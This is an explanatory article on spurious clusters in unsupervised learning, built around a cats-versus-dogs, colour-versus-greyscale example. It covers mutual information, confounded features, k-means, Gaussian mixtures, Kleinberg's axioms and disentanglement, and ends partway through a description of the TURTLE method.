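# Spurious clusters in unsupervised learning: when data are grouped by features irrelevant to the task

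## What makes a cluster spurious?

Clustering algorithms divide a dataset into groups of similar items without using labels. Companies use them to group customers, and medical researchers use them to look for subtypes of a disease. A cluster is spurious if it reflects a real regularity in the data that is either irrelevant to the distinction the user cares about or correlated with it only because of how the data were collected.

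Suppose someone wants to separate 200 photographs of cats from 200 of dogs, where half of each are in colour and half in greyscale. They run a clustering algorithm, ask for two groups, and get one of colour photographs and one of greyscale. The algorithm ran correctly. There are four kinds of photograph, 100 of each, and they can be paired into two groups in three ways: by animal, by colour, or crosswise, with the colour cats next to the greyscale dogs. Asking for two groups does not favour animal over colour, or even rule out the crosswise grouping, which hardly anybody would want.

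### Labels, features and representations

In supervised learning, every training item has a label, the answer that the learner should give. Gaillard's course notes *Unsupervised Learning* (2018) list pictures of cats and dogs as the first example. The task is the distinction the user cares about, and the labels record it. Clustering is a form of unsupervised learning, in which the items have no labels. A feature is any measurable property of an item, such as the shape of the animal in a photograph or the photograph's saturation (the strength of its colours, which is zero in greyscale). A partition divides the dataset into groups so that each item falls in exactly one, and a cluster is one group in a partition that an algorithm produced without labels.

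With labels, training would soon eliminate the colour grouping. The rule "colour means cat" is wrong on 200 of the 400 photographs, no better than a coin toss, and a supervised learner is penalised for each error. In *Clustering*, an essay on how to judge clustering algorithms, Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009) explain that a supervised problem has a loss function, a formula for scoring mistakes that defines precisely what the user wants. Clustering has no such formula, because people use the results in too many different ways.

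Many systems cluster a representation of the photographs instead of the photographs themselves. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, which a neural network turns into a vector of perhaps a few hundred. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a representation as any function of the input, possibly with some randomness in it. A representation therefore cannot contain more information about the label than the input did, and it can easily contain less. If the representation of each photograph were only its average saturation, an algorithm could split the photographs perfectly by colour, but no algorithm could recover which animal each one shows.

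People group the same objects differently when nobody gives them a criterion. In *Crowdclustering*, Gomes, Welinder and colleagues imagine one worker who sorts a set of objects into tall and short and another who sorts the same set into red and blue. Both are right, and together their sortings imply four basic groups. They also ran an experiment with 1,000 pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes. Online workers grouped a few pictures at a time, without category definitions. A statistical model then combined their answers into 11 groups, whereas a single expert had named 13 categories. One worker's distinctions followed the 11 groups closely, while another often merged several of them. The largest group combined three of the expert's indoor categories, which is reasonable because all three contain pictures of rooms.

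### A correct description that serves the wrong task

An archivist sorting the same 400 photographs by age would find the partition by colour useful, since greyscale prints tend to be older, but would have no use for the partition into cats and dogs. Whether a cluster is spurious therefore depends on the task.

Guyon and colleagues defend this view at length, writing that a clustering "may be wonderful or terrible" depending on its use. They call it dangerous to score clustering algorithms by their agreement with class labels, because different sets of features in one dataset can support completely different clusterings, and a very reasonable clustering can make a very bad classifier. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) adds that "one could even argue" that a clustering that differs from the known grouping may be of more scientific interest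 than one that reproduces it. This argument has some merit, since a user who gets colour clusters has learned that the pile mixes two kinds of photograph. Guyon and colleagues list detecting such unwanted groupings among the proper uses of clustering.

*What are the true clusters?* (2015) looks for a position between the view that clustering is arbitrary and the belief that every dataset has one natural clustering. What counts as a good clustering depends on the context and the aim, so researchers should first state what kind of cluster their problem requires, and can then ask which methods find clusters of that kind. Spuriousness also depends on the task, but once somebody has fixed the task, whether the colour partition helps with it is a question of fact.

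A cluster can only be spurious relative to a task. *Visual Representations* (2014) similarly argues that if nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is the trivial one that stores all the data, because the task could be a question about a single pixel.

A spurious cluster in this sense is different from one that merely fits noise. Statisticians test for noise by checking whether a fresh sample from the same source would give similar clusters. The split between colour and greyscale would pass easily, because another 400 photographs would fall into the same two groups, but those groups still wouldn't separate cats from dogs as the user wanted. Guyon and colleagues accept that some uses of clustering need statistical significance, but deny that it is ever sufficient.

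Research on spurious correlations in classifiers has reached a similar conclusion. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or through a third variable rather than from a causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found that only 12 relied on causality. The rest gave practical reasons, often several in one paper: the correlation does not generalise to unseen data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is not one a human would use (53). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and mostly reflects what the developer intended. One of their examples is a photograph of a person holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The photograph is labelled "tench", and the person counts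 as irrelevant only because the list of labels does not include "angler".

### Three ways colour can relate to the label

How much a feature has to do with a label is something one can measure. The usual quantity is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives, on average, about another. For a label Y and a feature F it is

I(Y; F) = H(Y) − H(Y | F)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures how uncertain one is about the label before looking, and H(Y | F) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the feature. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, H(Y) is exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent and never negative. In practice one has to estimate it from a labelled sample, but for a pile with known counts it follows directly from the table.

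In the pile as described so far, colour is independent of the label:

| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 100 | 100 |
| Dogs | 100 | 100 |

Half of the colour photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the same is true of the greyscale ones. Knowing whether a photograph is in colour still leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the animal, so the mutual information between colour and animal is zero. If colour also doesn't help when combined with other features, it is a task-irrelevant feature, and the colour clusters contain no information about which animal a photograph shows.

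Now suppose that the photographs come from two places. A kennel club's old archive supplies 200 greyscale prints, 180 of them of dogs. The other 200 are recent phone pictures, all in colour, and 180 of them show cats. Colour and label are then correlated in the training data:

| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 180 | 20 |
| Dogs | 20 | 180 |

The mutual information is now about 0.53 bits, but being a dog does not make a photograph grey. A picture's source determines its colour and also makes one animal more likely than the other. Within each source, colour does not vary, so it cannot predict anything. Statisticians call a common cause like the source a confounder, and colour in this pile is a confounded feature. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) recounts a much-repeated story with the same structure, which it explicitly calls a legend. The US military wanted a model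 that could recognise tanks, but the pictures with tanks and the pictures without them were taken on days with different weather, and the model learned to rely on the blue of the sky.

A confounded correlation can still be useful if its cause is stable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting a bright lamp would not raise the sea, but moonlight can be used to predict the tides fairly well. The correlation with colour in the pile of photographs has no such stable cause. It lasts only as long as the photographs keep coming from the kennel club and the phones in the same proportions, and it ends when someone adds a box of old cat pictures.

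The colour partition of this pile looks like a success. It agrees with the labels on 360 of the 400 photographs, so a user who checks a handful may well see no error. CIFAR-10S is an image benchmark designed to have this kind of correlation between colour and class.

Finally, the archive might hold only dogs and the phones only cats. Colour then coincides with the label in every training example:

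| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 200 | 0 |
| Dogs | 0 | 200 |

The mutual information is now the full 1 bit, so partitioning by colour and partitioning by animal give the same clusters. Nobody can tell from these photographs which feature the algorithm used, even with labels for all 400, because both features fit the labels perfectly. With the kennel club's 180 dogs and 20 cats, animal and colour still disagreed on 40 photographs, whereas here they agree on all of them.

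Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a small experiment of this kind with labelled data. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Shape, location and number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the training pictures correctly, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from those data which rule they intended. The design of a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, would have prevented it from learning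 the location rule, even though that rule fits the data.

The stars and moons also show why a task-irrelevant feature must be uninformative both alone and in combination with other features. If all four corners are equally common, knowing only that a shape is on the left, or only that it is at the top, gives zero bits of information about whether it is a star, but knowing both tells you which it is.

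### Nuisances and shortcuts

"Nuisance" is the common technical term for variation that gets in the way of a task, and authors use it in two different senses. A nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense affects the data but has zero mutual information with the label, so the two are independent. They prove that one can always write the data as a function of the label and some such nuisance. Colour is part of that nuisance in the balanced pile, but it cannot be in the pile with 180 colour cats and 180 greyscale dogs, because there it is informative about the label. Whether a photograph has the usual colour for its animal is independent of the label in that pile, because it is true of 90% of the cats and 90% of the dogs.

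Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use "nuisance" more broadly. Their nuisance can predict the label in the training data, as grass predicts cows and snow predicts penguins, as long as that relation can change between datasets. They vary only how often each animal appears against each background, and keep fixed the share of each animal and how an animal looks against a given background. This kind of nuisance is the confounded feature from the kennel club example. It is safer to distinguish it from a task-irrelevant feature, because a confounded feature helps a good deal in predicting the label until the data change, whereas a task-irrelevant one doesn't help in any dataset.

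A confounded feature is a property of the photographs and does no damage by itself. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a feature, works on the training data, and fails when the correlation changes. The rule "colour means cat" is right on 90% of the kennel club pile, half of the balanced pile, and only 10% of a pile with the proportions reversed, which is far worse than guessing. Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen even to a model that makes the best possible use of its training distribution. A clustering algorithm has no labels connecting its groups to cats, so it does not produce such a rule. The colour clusters become a shortcut when a user looks through one, sees mostly cats, and labels it "cats".

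## Why would a clustering algorithm separate colour from greyscale images?

Whether a clustering algorithm separates colour from greyscale photographs depends on the algorithm and on the numbers that describe each photograph. The best-known algorithm, k-means, makes this split in a simplified version of the collection, but on raw pixels it is more likely to separate bright photographs from dark ones. The usual explanation, that an algorithm finds colour first because it is the most obvious difference between the photographs, is therefore not always true.

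### The k-means objective

In 1967 MacQueen, in *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, gave the name k-means to a process that divides a population into k sets. He claimed only that its partitions appear "reasonably efficient in the sense of within-class variance". The method treats each item as a point, with one coordinate for each number in its description. The centre of a group is the mean of its points, and k-means looks for the partition that minimises

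J = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the i-th of n points, m(i) is the centre of its group, and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. J is the mean squared distance from a point to its centre. Splitting one group into two equal halves lowers J by a quarter of the squared distance between the two new centres, so the best splits are those that move the group means far apart.

The standard procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from k centres, often k data points picked at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can raise J, so the procedure always stops, but it may not find the best partition.

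### Four kinds of photograph as four points

Suppose that two numbers describe each photograph, the first for colour and the second for the animal. The balanced pile then has four kinds of photograph at the points (±a, ±b). With a = 3 and b = 1, colour cats are at (3, 1), colour dogs at (3, −1), greyscale cats at (−3, 1) and greyscale dogs at (−3, −1). The overall mean is (0, 0), and every point lies at a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 from it. There are seven ways to divide four points into two groups:

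| Partition | J |
|---|---|
| No split | 10 |
| Colour against greyscale | 1 |
| Cats against dogs | 9 |
| Crosswise | 10 |
| One kind against the other three (four ways) | 6.67 |

Splitting by colour puts the centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so only the distance along the animal axis remains, and J = b² = 1. Splitting by animal gives J = a² = 9, which is worse even than separating one kind of image from the rest.

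Lloyd's algorithm can still separate cats from dogs here, but only by getting stuck in a local optimum. If it starts from the two colour points, each greyscale point joins the centre of its own animal, the centres move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no point changes group again. Two of the six pairs of starting points lead to this result. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns that different starts can end in noticeably worse partitions, and recommends k-means++, which spreads the starting centres apart. k-means++ draws the second centre with probability proportional to its squared distance from the first. In this example, that better optimisation cuts the chance of a split between cats and dogs from one in three to one in twenty.

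The result depends on the units. Dividing the colour coordinate by 6 moves the points to (±0.5, ±1). The colour split then leaves J = 1 and the animal split leaves J = 0.25, so k-means separates the same photographs into cats and dogs. Standardising the data, a common precaution that gives every axis the same variance, produces a tie, because the points are then at (±1, ±1) and both splits leave J = 1.

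Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, called the first principal component, then the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In the four-point example, the first component is the colour axis, with variance 9, and the second is the animal axis, with variance 1. *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (Ding and He) proves that PCA solves a relaxed version of the k-means problem, in which membership of a group can be any real number instead of yes or no. For two groups, J cannot fall below the total variance minus the variance along the first component. In the example, this limit is 10 − 9 = 1, and the colour split reaches it.

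A direction with high variance may carry little information about the classes. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) examined CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The first 16 principal components account for about 72% of the variance. Networks given only those components reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images but generalised poorly. Some directions with very little variance were useful for classification.

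Researchers often rescale the data on purpose. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) ran k-means with 256 centres on 400,000 small patches of natural images. The centres were mostly blurry patterns, because most of the variation in images is of that kind. After whitening, a transformation that gives all principal components equal variance, the same algorithm produced edges and checkerboards. In astronomy, *Galaxy cluster characterization with machine learning techniques* (2025) used k-means to sort 1,818 images into three groups. The astronomers first divided each image by the sum of its pixels to make shape the key factor instead of the total amount of light. Both rescalings work like shrinking one axis of the four-point example until another decides the result.

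### Why raw pixels favour brightness

The four-point example assumes an axis with colour photographs at one end and greyscale ones at the other, but raw pixels contain no such axis.

A standard conversion to greyscale takes the red, green and blue values of each pixel, computes the weighted average

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

and writes Y into all three channels. This is a linear projection. It is linear because averaging two images and then converting the result gives the same image as converting both and then averaging. It is a projection because converting a second time changes nothing. If the greyscale half of the pile shows the same kinds of scene as the colour half, the mean greyscale image is therefore just the greyscale version of the mean colour image. The two means differ only by the average tint, the colour that remains after one averages over ginger cats, green lawns and blue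 cushions.

Opposite tints largely cancel, so this remainder should be small. Suppose, generously, that the average tint shifts each channel by 10 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and that pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels. The colour split then lowers J by 10²/4 = 25 per channel, or about 0.7% of the variance of 3,600.

By the estimate below, splitting images by brightness lowers J some twenty times as much as the colour split does. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) applied PCA to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, cropped to the main object and shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. The first component runs from dark images to bright ones and explains about 24% of the variance. The fourth runs from orange to sky blue and explains 3.3%, and the twelfth runs from violet to green and explains 1.24%. If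 brightness follows a bell curve, splitting the images at the mean removes 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in that direction, which is about 15% of the total.

It would not help either if the orange–blue component came first. A greyscale photograph has no tint, so it lies in the middle of that scale, with orange photographs on one side and blue ones on the other. Two-group k-means always separates its groups by a flat boundary halfway between their centres. If opposite tints are equally common among photographs that would look the same in greyscale, a flat boundary can sort at most 75% of the balanced pile correctly, by putting all the greyscale photographs on one side along with half of the colour ones.

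Splitting the images by animal hardly lowers J on raw pixels either. Cats and dogs appear in many positions and against many kinds of background, so the average cat image and the average dog image are similar blurs.

The published evidence points towards brightness, but it is indirect. *Museum Painting Retrieval* (2021) used k-means to arrange a museum's paintings for an online exhibition, and the first clustering, by colour, produced one set of bright paintings and one of dark ones. A more direct test would convert a random half of a set of photographs to greyscale, cluster the raw pixels into two groups, and measure how closely those groups match the converted and unconverted halves.

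de la Rosa, Rivera and colleagues (2023), in *PARDINUS*, worked with 45,728 photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in Spain. They compared five inputs for k-means, including histograms (counts of how many pixels have each value) and greyscale versions of these, and raw RGB images gave the best-separated groups. They settled on seven groups. The night pictures in this collection are black and white and look alike wherever the camera stood. They are also very dark, since the flash lights up only part of the scene, so a group of night pictures could come from brightness alone. de la Rosa and colleagues did not measure how well the groups agreed with colour, and had no need to. They wanted to group the pictures by their surroundings, so that a separate network could learn what each kind of empty scene looks like and an animal would then stand out. For that purpose a group of night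 pictures is exactly right.

### Saturation as a computed feature

K-means does separate colour from greyscale images when given saturation as a feature. One common definition of a pixel's saturation is the difference between its largest and smallest channel values, divided by the largest. A reddish pixel with the values (200, 100, 100) and a bluish-green one with (100, 200, 200) average to (150, 150, 150), a neutral grey, so both tints vanish in the mean image. But each pixel has a saturation of 0.5, so their average saturation is also 0.5. Opposite colours can't cancel in this average because saturation is a nonlinear function of the pixel values and is never negative.

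If the average saturation of each photograph is the only input, the greyscale photographs all have a value of zero. K-means will then separate them from the colour ones almost perfectly, unless many of the colour photographs are very pale. Adding saturation to the raw pixels as one more number would have practically no effect on the clusters. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, with a total variance of about 11 million under the assumptions above, while a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. Saturation would need a much larger weight to make a difference.

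Hilasaca and Paulovich (2019) built a tool for choosing such weights, described in *Visual Feature Fusion and its Application to Support Unsupervised Clustering Tasks*. It first scales the distances for each type of feature, such as colour or texture, to the same range, so that no type dominates merely because of its units. The user then turns a dial to adjust the balance between the types and sees how the arrangement of a small sample of images changes. The tool then applies the chosen weights to the whole collection. The user chooses the weights because clustering has no cost function that could set them.

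### Why a Gaussian mixture can find the split from raw pixels

Other algorithms, such as Gaussian mixture models, can separate groups that have the same mean. A Gaussian mixture model assumes that each group follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with its own mean and variances. *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) compares fitting such a model to stretching a template of a cluster until it fits the data. The measure of fit is the likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the observed data. The usual fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation, alternates between estimating the probability that each item belongs to each group and refitting the groups to those estimates.

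K-means corresponds to the special case in which every group has the same tiny variance in every direction, so only the means can differ. If the variances can also differ, a narrow group can sit inside a wide one. Greyscale and colour photographs are arranged this way in pixel space, because greyscale images don't vary at all in the colour directions.

To calculate the size of the effect, one can rotate the three channels of each pixel into one brightness coordinate, proportional to R + G + B, and two colour coordinates at right angles to it. Both colour coordinates are zero whenever R = G = B. The rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it makes no difference to k-means. A 32 by 32 image now has 1,024 brightness coordinates and 2,048 colour coordinates. The calculation makes these assumptions:

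- Half of the photographs are greyscale.
- The average tint is zero, and brightness has the same distribution in both halves.
- Within each group all coordinates vary independently (the covariance matrix is diagonal).
- Each colour coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 levels in colour photographs and 0.5 levels in greyscale ones, where the 0.5 stands for noise from rounding or scanning.

A single Gaussian has to cover both halves, so its variance in each colour coordinate is (10² + 0.5²)/2 = 50.125. The average log-likelihood of a Gaussian with a fitted variance v is −½ ln(2πev). Two Gaussians can use the variances 100 and 0.25 instead, and the average gain for each colour coordinate is

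½ ln 50.125 − ¼ (ln 100 + ln 0.25) = ½ ln(50.125 / 5) ≈ 1.15 nats

Over 2,048 coordinates, the gain is about 2,360 nats per image. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Uncertainty about which group an image belongs to reduces the gain by only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. On the same data, the colour split would not lower J, because both groups have the same mean.

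Splitting by brightness improves the fit far less under this model. If about a quarter of the variance of each brightness coordinate comes from the overall brightness of the image, dividing the photographs into a bright half and a dark half raises the log-likelihood by roughly 90 nats per image. The colour split also easily justifies a second group under the Bayesian information criterion, which Ohl and colleagues describe. This criterion doubles the total log-likelihood and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. For 400 photographs, the colour split adds about 1.9 million to the first term, while the penalty for the 6,145 additional parameters is about 37,000.

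The figure of 2,360 depends heavily on the assumptions, including the noise level of 0.5, which is partly a choice. Every tenfold reduction in the noise level adds another 1.15 nats per coordinate. With no noise the likelihood would be infinite, so software normally adds a small constant to each variance.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Colour in photographs is spatially smooth, so if one pixel of a lawn is green, its neighbours almost certainly are too, and they add little evidence. Suppose that colour is constant within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. An image then has 64 blocks with two colour coordinates each, and a model that allows for correlations captures all of the colour variation in 128 directions instead of 2,048. Each of the 128 has a standard deviation of 40 levels and adds 1.84 nats to the gain. The other 1,920 contain only noise in both groups and add nothing, so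 the total falls to about 236 nats. If each photograph had one uniform tint, only two directions would remain, and the gain would be under 6 nats. A model with a diagonal covariance would still gain 2,360 nats in all these cases, because it treats every pixel as separate evidence.

Most of the advantage of separating colour from greyscale disappears if a user fits a mixture with diagonal covariances directly to the red, green and blue values. Each channel of a greyscale photograph varies from dark to bright much as it does in a colour one. The greyscale photograph differs because its three channels are equal, and a diagonal model cannot represent that unless the coordinates are rotated first. A full covariance matrix can, but with 3,072 coordinates it has 4.7 million free entries per group, far too many to estimate from 400 photographs. A practical compromise is to allow correlations only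 between the three channels of the same pixel.

Expectation–maximisation also finds only a local maximum of the likelihood, so a run that starts from a brightness split may never reach the colour split. Nor do Gaussian mixtures always outperform k-means on real images. *Generalized Categorisation of Digital Pathology Whole Image Slides using Unsupervised Learning* (2020) compared the two on microscope images of tissue, and k-means did better. Its best completeness score, which measures how far the members of each true class end up in the same cluster, was 0.54 on the test images. The study then used average colours and the amounts of two tissue stains as features, and the algorithms could separate the white background from fatty tissue.

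### What "obvious" means to an algorithm

People notice at once whether a photograph is in colour, but k-means separates colour from greyscale images only if the difference moves the group means far apart in the units the user supplied. This happens when the input is saturation, but not when it is raw pixels. For a Gaussian mixture, a difference in spread is enough, provided that the covariance can represent it and the fitting procedure finds it. As Ohl and colleagues put it, clustering algorithms differ mainly in the kind of cohesion they assume.

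None of these criteria involves the label. If an algorithm using one of them separates colour from greyscale images, that is evidence about means, variances and units, and the same would be true if it grouped the images by animal. When a system clusters a neural network's representation instead of pixels, the network's training determines which differences are large.

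## Can any algorithm find the right grouping without labels?

No algorithm can find the right grouping for every task without labels, because people may supply the same 400 photographs but want them grouped differently. An algorithm could still succeed for most of the distinctions people care about, if those distinctions share a property that can be detected in unlabelled data. Several theorems show that this requires an assumption, and some recent methods do surprisingly well by making one.

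### Counting shared properties

An algorithm cannot group items by how many properties they share until someone decides which properties count. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, derived in 1969 and named after Andersen's story, shows that if every property counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The four kinds of photograph are enough to show why. Treat a property as the set of kinds that have it, so that "in colour" is the set of colour cats and colour dogs. Each kind can be in or out of a set, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible properties. Any two kinds have exactly four of them in common:

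| Pair | Properties that both have |
|---|---|
| Colour cat, colour dog | in colour; not a greyscale cat; not a greyscale dog; any photograph |
| Colour cat, greyscale cat | a cat; not a colour dog; not a greyscale dog; any photograph |
| Colour cat, greyscale dog | a colour cat or a greyscale dog; not a colour dog; not a greyscale cat; any photograph |

In general, any two of n distinct items share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ possible properties.

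We can't exclude the grouping "a colour cat or a greyscale dog" just because it looks like an artificial compound. Which groupings look compound depends on the vocabulary, and logic alone doesn't favour one vocabulary over another. Suppose a language had a single word for this grouping, say "matched", and no word for colour. Its speakers would have to describe a colour photograph as "a matched cat or an unmatched dog", and colour would look like the artificial compound.

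Giving some properties more weight than others breaks the tie. If "in colour" and "in greyscale" each count three times as much as any other property, a colour cat and a colour dog score 6 in common, while a colour cat and a greyscale cat still score 4. Every algorithm that measures distance weights properties in some way, and in k-means the weights depend on the units of the data. The theorem doesn't show that all weightings are equally good. Someone who meets a tiger is right to give a lot of weight to its resemblance to other tigers because tigers are dangerous, but counting properties wouldn't reveal that danger.

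### Kleinberg's three axioms

Another approach is to write down what any reasonable clustering method should do and see which methods remain. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, tried this for functions that take a table of distances between items and return a partition. He considered three requirements:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
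- **Richness.** For every possible partition, there is some table of distances that produces it.
- **Consistency.** If distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the partition does not change.

No function satisfies all three. Suppose one did. Richness means that some table of distances makes the function put every photograph in its own cluster. Suppose the largest distance in that table is 5. All its distances are between clusters, so consistency requires the same result for any table whose distances are all at least 5. Richness also means that some other table gives the two colour groups. If the smallest distance in that table is 1, multiplying every distance by 5 makes them all at least 5. Scale invariance then requires the function to return the two colour groups again, but consistency requires it to return 400 separate clusters.

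Kleinberg proves the stronger result that a function with scale invariance and consistency can never produce both a partition and a finer subdivision of it. He also shows that any two of the requirements are compatible, using single linkage, which starts with every item in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. Single linkage satisfies all but richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters, all but scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and all but consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

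The theorem is therefore no obstacle for a user who asks for exactly two groups, because fixing the number of groups already gives up richness. Single linkage then meets the other two requirements, and it returns the colour groups on the four points (±3, ±1) from the k-means example.

*Measures of Clustering Quality*, by Ackerman and Ben-David, attributes Kleinberg's result to his consistency axiom and rejects the common reading that clustering cannot be defined. Moving the members of each cluster closer together should raise confidence in a partition, but it can also make a different partition better still. In the paper's example, six good clusters move until they form three tight pairs, and a partition into three becomes more natural. The paper therefore proposes axioms for a score that rates partitions. Consistency then requires only that such changes never worsen a partition's score,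 so another partition's score can improve more. These axioms are compatible, even with an added axiom that the score cannot depend on the identity of particular items.

The "weakest link" is one score that satisfies these axioms. It divides the longest step needed to get between any two items in the same cluster, moving only through members of that cluster, by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower scores are better. For the points (±3, ±1), the colour split scores 2/6 = 0.33 and the animal split scores 6/2 = 3. Dividing the colour coordinate by 6 changes these scores to 2 and 0.5, so the animal split now scores better. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this reversal because it only applies when all distances change by the same factor.

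Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, avoid the contradiction by letting the method return a hierarchy, or tree of nested clusters. When tighter groups form inside a cluster, the hierarchy can keep that cluster and add the new ones beneath it. Kuroda and colleagues prove that uncountably many methods satisfy the hierarchical versions of the axioms. Their results can differ greatly, but any finite number of these methods agree on clusters that are far enough apart.

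A hierarchy also can't contain both partitions in the running example. Any two of its clusters must be nested or disjoint, but the colour photographs and the cats overlap without either group containing the other. A tree with branches for colour and greyscale photographs can divide each branch into cats and dogs, but it has no branch for all cats. The user would have to recognise the two cat groups and join them.

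### Factors that unlabelled data cannot identify

Neural networks can learn their own features, so they might seem to solve this problem. Researchers in representation learning often assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, position and colour, generate each image. They call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate. Colour and kind of animal would then have separate coordinates, and the user would only have to choose which one to group by.

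Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more continuous factors that vary independently. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z (the partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ are non-zero almost everywhere).

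Any model that generates images from z can be rewritten to generate the same images from f(z). A method that uses only the images cannot distinguish the two models. If its representation is disentangled for one model's factors, it is completely entangled for the other's.

In the simplest case, two independent factors each follow a standard bell curve. Let z₁ be how warm the colours are and z₂ how large the animal is. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow standard bell curves, but each mixes colour with size. Something similar happens in the balanced pile, although the theorem only covers continuous factors. Colour and animal there behave like two independent coin tosses, and so do colour and "matched". Either pair produces the same four kinds of photograph in equal numbers.

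The theorem applies to arbitrary generating processes, and Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may still be possible in practice. Real images may have structure that a well-chosen method can use. This requires assumptions about the model, so that it settles on particular factors, and about the data, so that those factors are the true ones. The theorem also covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It assumes that the method sees only separate observations, so it does not cover video, where successive frames are related, or pairs of images known to share a factor. A particular network may well find the right factors, but it is difficult to know whether it has.

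Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple objects, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

### Returning several partitions

Some data support several good partitions. Clevr-4, for example, is an image collection designed to have four. For such data, an algorithm could return more than one partition and let the user choose. The user's purpose, which Guyon and colleagues consider essential to judging a clustering, would then guide the choice.

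Caruana and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called meta clustering, in 2006. A program produces many partitions of the same data, for instance by weighting the features randomly, and then groups similar partitions so that the user only has to look at a few types. In the four-point example, if the colour and animal coordinates each get a random weight between 0 and 1 and k-means always finds its best split, it separates cats from dogs whenever the animal weight is more than three times the colour weight. This happens in one run out of six. The other five runs group the points by colour, and none produces the crosswise groups. A user who looks at one partition of each type would recognise the right one immediately. With raw pixels this would probably fail, because no simple weighting of pixels makes all cats look alike.

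Non-redundant clustering, which Gondek and Hofmann introduced in 2004, starts from a partition the user already knows and doesn't want to see again. Given the known partition Z and the features X, the method searches for a new partition C with high conditional mutual information I(C; X | Z), the information that C gives about the features once Z is known. If Z is the colour partition, grouping by colour again scores zero because it adds no information.

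A simpler version with k-means shows how this brings out the animals. Subtract from each photograph the mean of its own colour group. The points (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both become (0, 1), and the two kinds of dog both become (0, −1). The k-means objective J changes as follows:

| Partition | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 10 | 1 |
| Colour against greyscale | 1 | 1 |
| Cats against dogs | 9 | 0 |
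| Crosswise | 10 | 1 |

The colour split no longer achieves anything, and the animal split is perfect.

Subtracting the means assumes that cats differ from dogs in the same direction in colour and in greyscale. Conditional information alone would not distinguish the animal partition from the crosswise one. Someone who knows that a photograph is in colour can infer from the label "matched" that it shows a cat, so both partitions provide one bit. Gondek and Hofmann therefore maximise the conditional information subject to further constraints.

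In real photographs, many features besides the animal remain after colour is removed. The algorithm might next group the photographs by brightness, and then by whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Each time, the user has to judge whether the grouping is right, which is itself a small amount of supervision.

### Searching for human classes in pretrained representations

Some recent methods return a single partition and often match the human labels closely. One of them is TURTLE, which Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, built on the representations of large pretrained networks. They mostly used CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, together with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The user supplies the images and the number of classes. TURTLE then works in steps:

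1. It proposes a labelling of all the images.
2. In each network's representation, it trains a linear classifier to reproduce that labelling.
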